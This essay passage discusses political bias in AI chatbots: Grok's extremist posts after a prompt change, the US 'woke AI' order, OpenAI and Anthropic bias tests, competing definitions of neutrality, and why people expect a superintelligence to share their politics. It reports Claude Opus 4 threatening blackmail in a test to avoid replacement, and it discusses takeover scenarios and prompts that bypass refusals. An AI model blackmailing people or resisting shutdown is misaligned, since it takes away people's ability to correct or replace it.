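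On July 8, 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." In its first response, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025), xAI said it was "training only truth-seeking." It apologized a few days later. According to the company's explanation, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update late on July 7 accidentally restored some old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. They told Grok not to worry about offending "people who are politically correct," to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to be engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok repeated and reinforced the extremism in other people's posts. Musk had described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts."

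The Decoder instead links the episode to the "politically incorrect" instruction in the newer prompt, which xAI withdrew and then restored on July 15. On either account, Grok hadn't weighed the evidence about Hitler and reached a conclusion. xAI had also run experiments to find which instructions caused the posts, which gave it better grounds for calling them a malfunction than dislike of what they said.

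### Two explanations of a leftward lean

Musk's best argument is about training text. In a July 13 post quoted by Maginative, he wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller mountain of right-wing nonsense, because "The right doesn't write very much!" A model trained on this text could lean left even if the left is not correct.

But a larger number of false left-wing claims doesn't show that the left is wrong more often. Suppose the internet contains 1,000 left-wing articles and 200 right-wing ones, and 10 percent of each are false. Then 100 left-wing articles and 20 right-wing ones would be false, even though both sides were equally reliable. To remove the falsehoods, a company would also have to identify them, and its staff might disagree with its critics about which claims were false.

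The opposite view is older than chatbots. In 2006, the comedian Stephen Colbert joked that "reality has a well-known liberal bias." In 2014, the economist Paul Krugman argued that conservatives were more likely than liberals to reject well-established facts for political reasons. Applied to chatbots, the argument is that a model trained on a large share of human knowledge will accept the scientific consensus on climate change and vaccines, and Republicans who reject that consensus will see a liberal bias.

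Grok provides some support for this argument. xAI sells businesses a version without the public chatbot's political instructions, and the Times found its answers much more neutral and similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If knowing more led a model to Musk's politics, xAI shouldn't have needed to tell Grok to move right. However, a model without those instructions is still influenced by the internet text it learned from and the answers its developers rewarded. Using expert opinion as the standard also wouldn't always favor the left, since most economists think rent control does more harm than good. And expert agreement about the climate can't settle whether abortion is wrong.

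On December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused the creators of nearly every major model of building secular and progressive views into its answers, as reported in Webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Some evidence supports the conservative case. In the study by Westwood and colleagues, both Republicans and Democrats saw a leftward slant in most models. Four days after Vance's accusation, Molloy replied in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (2026) that he may be making an exception for the one owner already caught pushing his own politics. Molloy could be right about this double standard even if most chatbots do lean left.

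Two leading models favor opposite parties when researchers force them to choose. In October 2026, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of almost 500 midterm races. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that Grok chose Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and GPT chose Democrats in 97 percent. The two models agreed on fewer than a tenth of the races. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used the developer version and required it to choose, whereas the ordinary ChatGPT app refused to pick a candidate. Tapan Parikh, who led the study, said that simple prompts could get around such refusals.

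The models' sources may explain much of this. Grok relied partly on conservative websites, and without web access it declined to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). A conservative and a liberal could each call one of these models undistorted, but they would need a reason other than the candidates it chose.

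xAI has also written an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, which it presents as less biased than Wikipedia. Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it, but this was true of only about half the Democrats. The difference depended on politicians' ideology rather than their party. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia moved the biographies of the most liberal politicians further left and those of the most conservative further right. A reader who looked up only conservatives would notice a rightward slant and miss the leftward one.

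### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, two weeks after the MechaHitler episode, President Trump signed an order on the language models that federal agencies buy. "The American people do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models," he said, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

The order, published as the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, allows agencies to buy only models that developers have built according to two principles:

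- **Truth-seeking:** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity," and admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality:** Models must be nonpartisan and must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI," meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

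Supporters of the order can point to real failures. It mentions a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, and another that celebrated the achievements of other groups but refused to celebrate those of white people. A government also has good reason to care whether the tools it buys are accurate. The order doesn't restrict what companies sell to everyone else, and it lets them meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt or other documents. So in principle, a company could sell the government a model with a political slant if it was open about it.

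The order settles some disputed questions in advance. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Researchers can test whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently because of race. If the evidence showed that they did, a truth-seeking model should report it, but an official might call the answer dogma. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) made the similar point that the order defines bias partly by the government's position on contentious issues.

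The guidance for agencies is milder. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI." Companies must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works, resources for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of bias tests. They had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules.

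*In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the guidance doesn't ban any particular model. This makes officials less likely to punish a company for an answer they dislike, but it also makes the principles harder to enforce. Hickok (2026) criticizes the guidance for letting companies evaluate their own models.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, then drafted a clause for AI contracts. By August, Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of it, including the "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA made some of the changes that industry groups had requested and issued the clause on October 1, and it took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA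 memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). The Pentagon issued its own guidance on the two principles that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

As of December 2026, the order is in force and agencies are writing its principles into contracts. The GSA issued its clause before formal rulemaking, so the wording could still change. The 2025 guidance will expire in December 2027 unless the White House extends it.

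### How OpenAI and Anthropic test for even-handedness

Companies that want to show their models are neutral need a way to measure neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions of a question, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal one to an equally charged conservative one. On immigration, for example, the neutral version asks what role the border plays in security and the economy, while the charged conservative version describes an invasion.

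Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). An answer scores higher if it dismisses the user's viewpoint, amplifies the user's slant, presents a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covers only one side where there are several "legitimate viewpoints," or refuses without good reason to discuss politics. The worst scores of two older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent better than their predecessors. Charged liberal questions produced more biased answers than charged conservative ones, which gives conservatives' complaints some support.

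OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT's responses showed signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If only one response in 1,000 were political, up to a tenth of the political responses could be biased. The test also left out answers that depend on web searches, and such searches seem to have strongly affected Grok's choice of candidates.

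Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), published a month later, describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair covers one topic from opposite political perspectives, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' health care policy and one to argue for the Republicans'. A model does badly if it writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The test separately measures how often the model mentions opposing views and how often it refuses.

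| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences among the top four are too small to matter. Claude and Grok also had the benefit of their system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini did not, and Anthropic found that these prompts can noticeably affect the results. One of Anthropic's own models did the main grading. When GPT-5 graded the same answers, it agreed with that model about even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent agreement in a similar test with human graders. But two models trained on similar text could agree because they make the same mistakes.

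Later Claude models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95 percent for Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Sonnet 4.6, and mentions a broader review with three outside organizations. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated in October, restates the company's goal of neutrality without giving new scores.

A model can score high on Anthropic's test and still have political preferences. Grok 4 scored 96 percent, and a later version chose Republicans almost every time when Convovo forced it to choose. The versions differ, but a single model could produce both results, just as a speechwriter could write equally well for both parties and always vote for the same one. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures of bias might give quite different results.

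Both companies also have to decide where even-handedness should apply. OpenAI asks for balance among legitimate viewpoints, and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus." Few people would want a chatbot to give equal time to the claim that the Earth is flat. But partisans also disagree about which viewpoints are legitimate, and a test can't settle that disagreement.

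### Three definitions of neutrality

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should build more nuclear power plants. In 2014, the Pew Research Center put this question to American adults and to members of a large scientific society. Among the adults, 45 percent were in favor and 51 percent were opposed, while 65 percent of the scientists were in favor. A chatbot could have used these results to give three different answers, each neutral by some definition:

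| Definition of neutrality | Answer |
|---|---|
| Equal treatment of both sides | No verdict, with equally strong cases for and against |
| Matching public opinion | No |
| Matching expert opinion | Yes |

Treating both sides equally lets users decide for themselves without having to trust the developer's politics. It works badly when one side has little evidence, because making both cases equally strong then means exaggerating the weaker one.

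Matching public opinion has democratic appeal, especially on questions of value. But by 2025, about six in ten American adults favored more nuclear plants, so a chatbot that followed the majority would have reversed its answer. Some people may have changed their minds for good reasons, such as rising demand for electricity, but the chatbot would have had to change its answer whether or not their reasons were good. Its developers would also have to choose which public it should follow, since majorities in Germany and France might disagree.

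Matching expert opinion makes most sense for factual questions, such as how many people different sources of power kill. Whether to build a nuclear plant also depends on how much risk people should accept and what they owe the generations that will inherit the waste, and a physicist has no special authority on either. Most of the scientists in the Pew survey weren't energy specialists. Conservatives may also distrust a standard based on scientists' opinions because American scientists lean heavily Democratic. On nuclear power, though, the scientists were closer to Republicans, who support it more than Democrats do.

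A chatbot could follow experts on factual questions and treat both sides equally on questions of value, which is roughly what OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for. This is probably the best available compromise, but many disputes are about which questions are factual. Anna might regard systemic racism as an established finding and want the chatbot to follow the experts, while Ben might regard it as an ideology and want both sides treated equally. They could also switch rules from one question to the next to suit themselves, as the Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards did when choosing comparison districts. A more intelligent chatbot could apply any of these rules more accurately, but someone would still have to choose one.

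## How the expectation affects public argument about AI, and what can correct it

Executives, activists and ordinary readers have publicly predicted, for different reasons, that a very intelligent AI would be good or would share their politics. Someone who expects a superintelligence to work out the right values for itself has little reason to care which neutrality rule a company picks today.

### Who has predicted a benevolent or like-minded AI

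The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis makes one of the fullest cases that a more intelligent AI may be more moral. In *Why Smarter AI May Mean Safer AI*, a mid-2026 article in the Metatrends newsletter, he argues that if reason can discover moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent machine will tend toward them, as it does toward correct mathematics, and would come to see cruelty as an error. This assumes that moral questions have answers, that intelligence leads to them and that a machine will act on them. He doesn't say that the answers would match his own politics.

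Diamandis's main example is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In 96 percent of trials in a fictional scenario, it threatened to reveal an engineer's affair after learning that the company planned to replace it. Newer Claude models never do this in the same test. But Anthropic achieved that through deliberate training, and Diamandis himself writes that "none of this makes alignment automatic."

*Solace*, an online article, cites research that describes people with IQs of 160 or more as unusually concerned with fairness, and concludes from this that intelligent systems will naturally care about our well-being. But those people also had human emotions and upbringings, which a machine may lack.

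The anarchist writer William Gillis (2018), in a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, defends the link between intelligence and motivation more carefully. He argues that a mind that is good at science must cope with radical changes in its picture of the world. If it discovers that the things it valued don't exist as it imagined them, it has to work out what to value instead. Gillis thinks such a mind can't keep its values separate from what it learns. That may be true, but a mind can revise its values without improving them, and Gillis leaves open which values it would end up with.

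Some people expect an AI to behave well without relying on moral truth. According to Edge's *Engines Of Freedom*, even a selfish machine should treat humans well, because doing so makes it more likely that the machine lives in a universe where greater intelligences treat it well too. Elon Musk still relies on curiosity to make an AI behave well, as he did in his plan for TruthGPT.

The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel challenged Musk on this in February 2026. Patel pointed out that Soviet and Nazi scientists discovered new physics, so a mind can be excellent at finding one kind of truth and still be one we wouldn't want to make more powerful. Musk replied that scientists stuck in a system don't necessarily believe in it. No doubt many didn't, but Patel's objection holds if even one good physicist did.

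Other predictions are more political. Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive, said in August 2025 that handing over completely to AI would be "our salvation" (The Singju Post, 2025). He expects 12 to 15 years of dystopia first, which he blames on human stupidity, capitalism and people who profit from war. Presumably he expects an AI in charge to reject the values he rejects. If so, his prediction depends on all four claims in the expectation of agreement. Manny, the Goodreads reviewer who expected a superintelligence to set up a democratic world government, argued more simply that it would have no ego and so wouldn't be tempted to favor its own family or nation.

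People can also connect AI with their politics without expecting it to share them. In 2018, the Chinese law professor Feng Xiang argued in the Washington Post that AI under market forces would create an oligopoly of data billionaires, but that China's socialist market economy might avoid this if AI allocated resources rationally (Quillette, *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?*, 2022). His argument is about which system AI would make workable, and it doesn't require AI to have political opinions. Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who is intrigued as a "classical liberal" by the idea that AI might take over core functions of the state, but fears it as a conservative.

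A person can hold strong political opinions without expecting a highly intelligent AI to share them. The libertarian economist Bryan Caplan has many such opinions, but he agreed with Yudkowsky that AIs are not "automatically nice" (Caplan, 2016).

### Effects on the debate

People who expect an AI's values to turn out well without deliberate effort have less reason to work on them. Suppose safety work would halve the chance of a superintelligence with terrible values. Someone who puts that chance at 60 percent expects the work to reduce it by 30 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 10 percent expects a reduction of only 5. The second person can reasonably do less if that estimate is sound, but even a 5-point reduction matters a great deal when the outcome could be human extinction.

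The fundraising experiment with Democratic donors suggests that confidence can reduce effort, but the link is weak in debates about AI. The forum user aidalahlou suggests that a mind better than humans at everything might also be better at goodness, yet favors some kind of pause in AI development. Musk told The Economist in July 2026 that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it," because the likeliest outcome is abundance for all (*Elon Musk on AI* (2026)). He also gave a different reason for not trying to stop AI, which is that he couldn't if he wanted to. But in the same interview, he proposed that competing companies review one another's models before release.

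The expectation can also make people more willing to hand over decisions to AI. Gawdat's view implies that keeping humans in control prolongs the dystopia. But if he is wrong about the machine's values, people may not be able to take the power back. By contrast, someone who dislikes a chatbot's charity donation can choose the next one herself. Another Goodreads reader raised a different objection to Manny's prediction, saying that a superintelligence that runs the world can't also establish democracy, and that Manny was describing a benevolent dictator.

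Many AI developers are less trusting. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* says of constantly self-improving systems that "we simply don't know what might emerge," and concludes that people will have to contain and align them forever.

Finally, people who call for "aligned AI" can mean different things by it. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025), which surveyed 1,800 Germans and 1,756 Americans, found strong support for adjusting AI systems' output to make it accurate and safe. Support was weaker for correcting biases in the output and for having AI portray the world as it should be, especially in Germany. Both aims require someone to decide what counts as fair or better. A politician who promises "safe, aligned AI" can therefore please nearly everyone until a developer has to decide how the system will handle a disputed issue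 such as affirmative action.

People's beliefs about AI already tend to match their party preferences on familiar subjects such as jobs and prices. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of about 6,000 Americans and Canadians that found this pattern.

### Whom the public wants to choose an AI's values

In 2022, AI safety researchers asked about 1,000 Americans how a society should settle moral disputes. The options included democracy, expert debate and thinking about the issue for a very long time. The researchers also described a future society where everyone is well-meaning, better educated than today's professors and much smarter than the smartest people alive. The vast majority of participants expected these methods to produce results a bit more like their own current views, both in general and in this future society.

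This study is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring the expectation of agreement directly. It concerned very intelligent people rather than a machine, the sample wasn't nationally representative, and the answers covered moral views in general rather than party politics. Still, participants disagreed sharply about abortion and immigration, so the future society couldn't move toward all of their views.

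Participants who expected a method to favor their views also tended to like it more, but the correlations were below 0.5, so this can't be the only reason they liked it.

In 2023 the same research project published a survey about AI itself, in which another 1,000 Americans considered three imaginary systems smarter than any human: a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot. The researchers described each AI as neither good nor evil, just very good at following its instructions, and asked who or what should determine those instructions. Letting the company decide was the least popular approach. Letting users decide was popular for the assistant but unpopular for the government adviser. The most popular approach overall was to have the AI consider many possible outcomes and choose the one it believed best for society.

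Anna and Ben could both choose that option because it doesn't say what "best" means. The researchers gave a similar example, which they called silly, of believers from different denominations who would happily let God decide what an AI should do because each expects God to agree with them. They saw this as a hopeful sign for cooperation, but as with Yudkowsky's proposal, the agreement might not last once people learned the answer.

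More recent surveys have asked about institutions. In spring 2025, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI (*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The most common answer was "none of the above," which Sargent and colleagues read as having no opinion, though it could also mean distrusting every option. Of those who named an institution, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership over the American government, private firms or a foreign government. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people in seven countries tended to prefer public regulation to company self-regulation, and international regulation to national.

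People also seem to want a say of their own. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) compared three ways for 746 people to help divide a budget for AI safety. They joined a discussion with AI agents, let an agent speak for them in such a discussion, or gave their opinions to a single AI that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves, and the single AI was the least popular. Letting an agent speak for them closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion.

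These results don't suggest that the public is eager to hand power to an AI. But the single AI was an ordinary current model, and people who expect a superintelligence to agree with them might feel differently about giving power to one.

### A biased source doesn't make a belief false

Rejecting a belief only because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose a man thinks it is noon because his clock shows twelve, and his wife tells him the clock stopped last week. He now has a reason to check another clock, but it could still be noon.

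The same applies to the expectation of agreement. If Anna would have expected a superintelligence to share her politics whatever they were, her confidence is not evidence about the machine. She should set it aside and see what her other reasons support. If she has a good argument that intelligent minds converge on equality, the fact that she also projects her views onto the machine doesn't refute it. Likewise, the strength of Diamandis's argument about moral truth depends on its premises, not on what he hopes for.

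Explaining other people's beliefs is also an easy way to avoid answering them. Someone who says that only the other side projects its politics onto AI is, like a naive realist, seeing bias in others but not in themselves. Most of the experiments concerned strangers, judges, God or chatbots. They make projection a plausible explanation for what people in general expect of a superintelligence, but they can't show why Gawdat or Manny holds that expectation.

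### Pessimists can project too

People who expect a hostile machine may also be imagining themselves or people they know. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people who tell stories about AI takeovers project an "alpha-male" desire for dominance onto intelligence. In 2017, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that when people in Silicon Valley imagine a superintelligence that destroys everything to reach its goal, they are imagining a ruthless corporation. Gillis argues that altruists who worry about AI learn to think of intelligence and goodness as unrelated because they mix with clever people who lack a conscience.

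A critic of AI optimism has argued the opposite, that people who expect minds to be nice by default have spent too much time with unusually nice friends. Both explanations could be true of the people they describe, but they aren't evidence of how a machine would behave.

The main argument for pessimism about AI applies even to a machine without human vices. A paperclip maximizer, a machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, could harm people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use and they might try to switch it off. Whether the argument succeeds depends on what goals developers would give the machine and how well they could control it.

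A belief can turn out to be right even when its source is poor. Many people presumably learned from films, which are bad evidence about machines, that an AI would fight back if humans tried to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 did roughly that when it resorted to blackmail in a test. According to Metatrends, Anthropic traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and eager to preserve itself. If so, such stories helped cause the behavior they predicted.

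People who expect an AI to be utterly alien can still project onto it, by filling the unknown with whatever they fear. Microsoft AI says, more cautiously, that nobody knows what will emerge. But someone who has no idea shouldn't be confident of disaster either.

### Three checks

Anna, who expects a superintelligence to support a wealth tax, can test that expectation by imagining that it has studied the question thoroughly and opposes the tax. If she would no longer call it intelligent, she has made agreement with her part of what she means by intelligence, and her prediction gives her no information about the machine. Some conclusions, such as that seven times eight is 54, should count against a machine's intelligence. But to count opposition to a wealth tax against it, Anna would need to point to a mistake other than the conclusion itself.

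The 2022 survey suggests that many people can pass a test like this, at least hypothetically. When participants had to assume that the very intelligent future society reached the opposite of their own view on abortion, they liked its methods less. But on average they still approved of six of the seven methods, all except going along with friends and family. However, people tend to agree with survey questions, and the participants had nothing to lose by accepting an imaginary defeat.

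In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Participants who were told to be as objective and unbiased as possible still thought the study supporting their side was better, and became more convinced of their original view, much like those who had received no such advice. This bias largely disappeared among participants who had to "consider the opposite" by asking themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if its result had been reversed.

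So telling oneself to be fair isn't enough, which matches the experiments with litigants, who became less biased when they listed weaknesses in their own case but not when they merely learned about the bias. Anna could write down two or three reasons why a superintelligence might side with Ben, but trying for a long list could backfire. In a 2002 study by Lawrence Sanna, Norbert Schwarz and Shevaun Stocker, asking people for ten reasons why an event could have turned out differently increased their hindsight bias, apparently because they struggled to find so many and took this as a sign that the outcome had been inevitable.

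**One correction is to state in advance what would count as an error.** In 2005, Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen published experiments in which people chose between a man and a woman for police chief. One candidate was streetwise and the other well educated. Participants tended to decide that whichever quality the man had mattered more. When they had to commit to their criteria before learning who the candidates were, they no longer favored the man.

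People can change their standard for an intelligent AI in the same way. Before a company releases its next model, Anna could write down how she expects it to answer ten policy questions and which answers would lower her confidence. If she plans to blame biased training for any answer she dislikes, she can't count the answers she likes as evidence either. Musk has done part of this by inviting people to check in 2036 whether AI has brought abundance. He also told Patel that reality is the best verifier because a badly designed rocket blows up. But a machine's moral mistake doesn't cause a comparable physical failure that would reveal it.

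None of these studies involved predictions about AI, so it is uncertain how well the checks would work there. They cost little to try.

### A socialist and a libertarian try the checks

Suppose Clara is a socialist, David is a libertarian, and each is 90 percent sure that a superintelligence would agree with them. Clara thinks, like Feng, that a machine with enough data could allocate resources better than markets do. David relies on the economist Ludwig von Mises, who argued that planners without market prices can't tell which uses of resources are most valuable. An article in Mises Wire quotes the socialist author Robert Heilbroner, who conceded in 1990 that Mises had been right.

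David asks Clara to imagine that the machine has studied every economy in history and recommends free markets. She says billionaires must have trained it. He asks whether she would have looked into its training if it had recommended socialism, and she admits she wouldn't have. Clara then asks David to imagine that the machine says it can plan better than a market. He says it can't have understood Mises. But Mises was writing about human planners, so a machine could understand him perfectly and still think it could plan better than a market.

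Next, each looks for reasons why the machine might agree with the other. Clara concedes that people often don't know what they want until they have to choose, and that whoever controlled the planning machine could abuse it. Gillis also makes the first point, writing that even "a superintelligent Stalin" couldn't perfectly satisfy the desires hidden in billions of brains, though a planner would only have to do better than a market, which is far from perfect too. David concedes that large retailers already plan the movement of millions of goods, and that markets respond little to the needs of people without money.

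They then agree on a test in which an AI would plan the supply of medicines in one region for three years, while a similar region kept its market. Clara says beforehand that she will become less confident that AI can make planning work if the planned region doesn't have fewer shortages at the same cost. David says he will become less confident in Mises if it does. A trial with medicines couldn't settle how to run a whole economy, but it could show that one of them is wrong about something.

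It couldn't settle all their disagreements. If the AI reduced shortages but nobody was allowed to open a competing pharmacy, Clara would probably accept that and David might not. So each now makes two estimates. Clara thinks there is a 70 percent chance that planning by AI would work better than markets, and a 50 percent chance that, if so, the AI would weigh equality against freedom as she does. That makes a 35 percent chance that it would agree with her. David is 80 percent sure that markets would work better and also gives the AI a 50 percent chance of sharing his priorities, which makes a 40 percent chance that it would agree with him.
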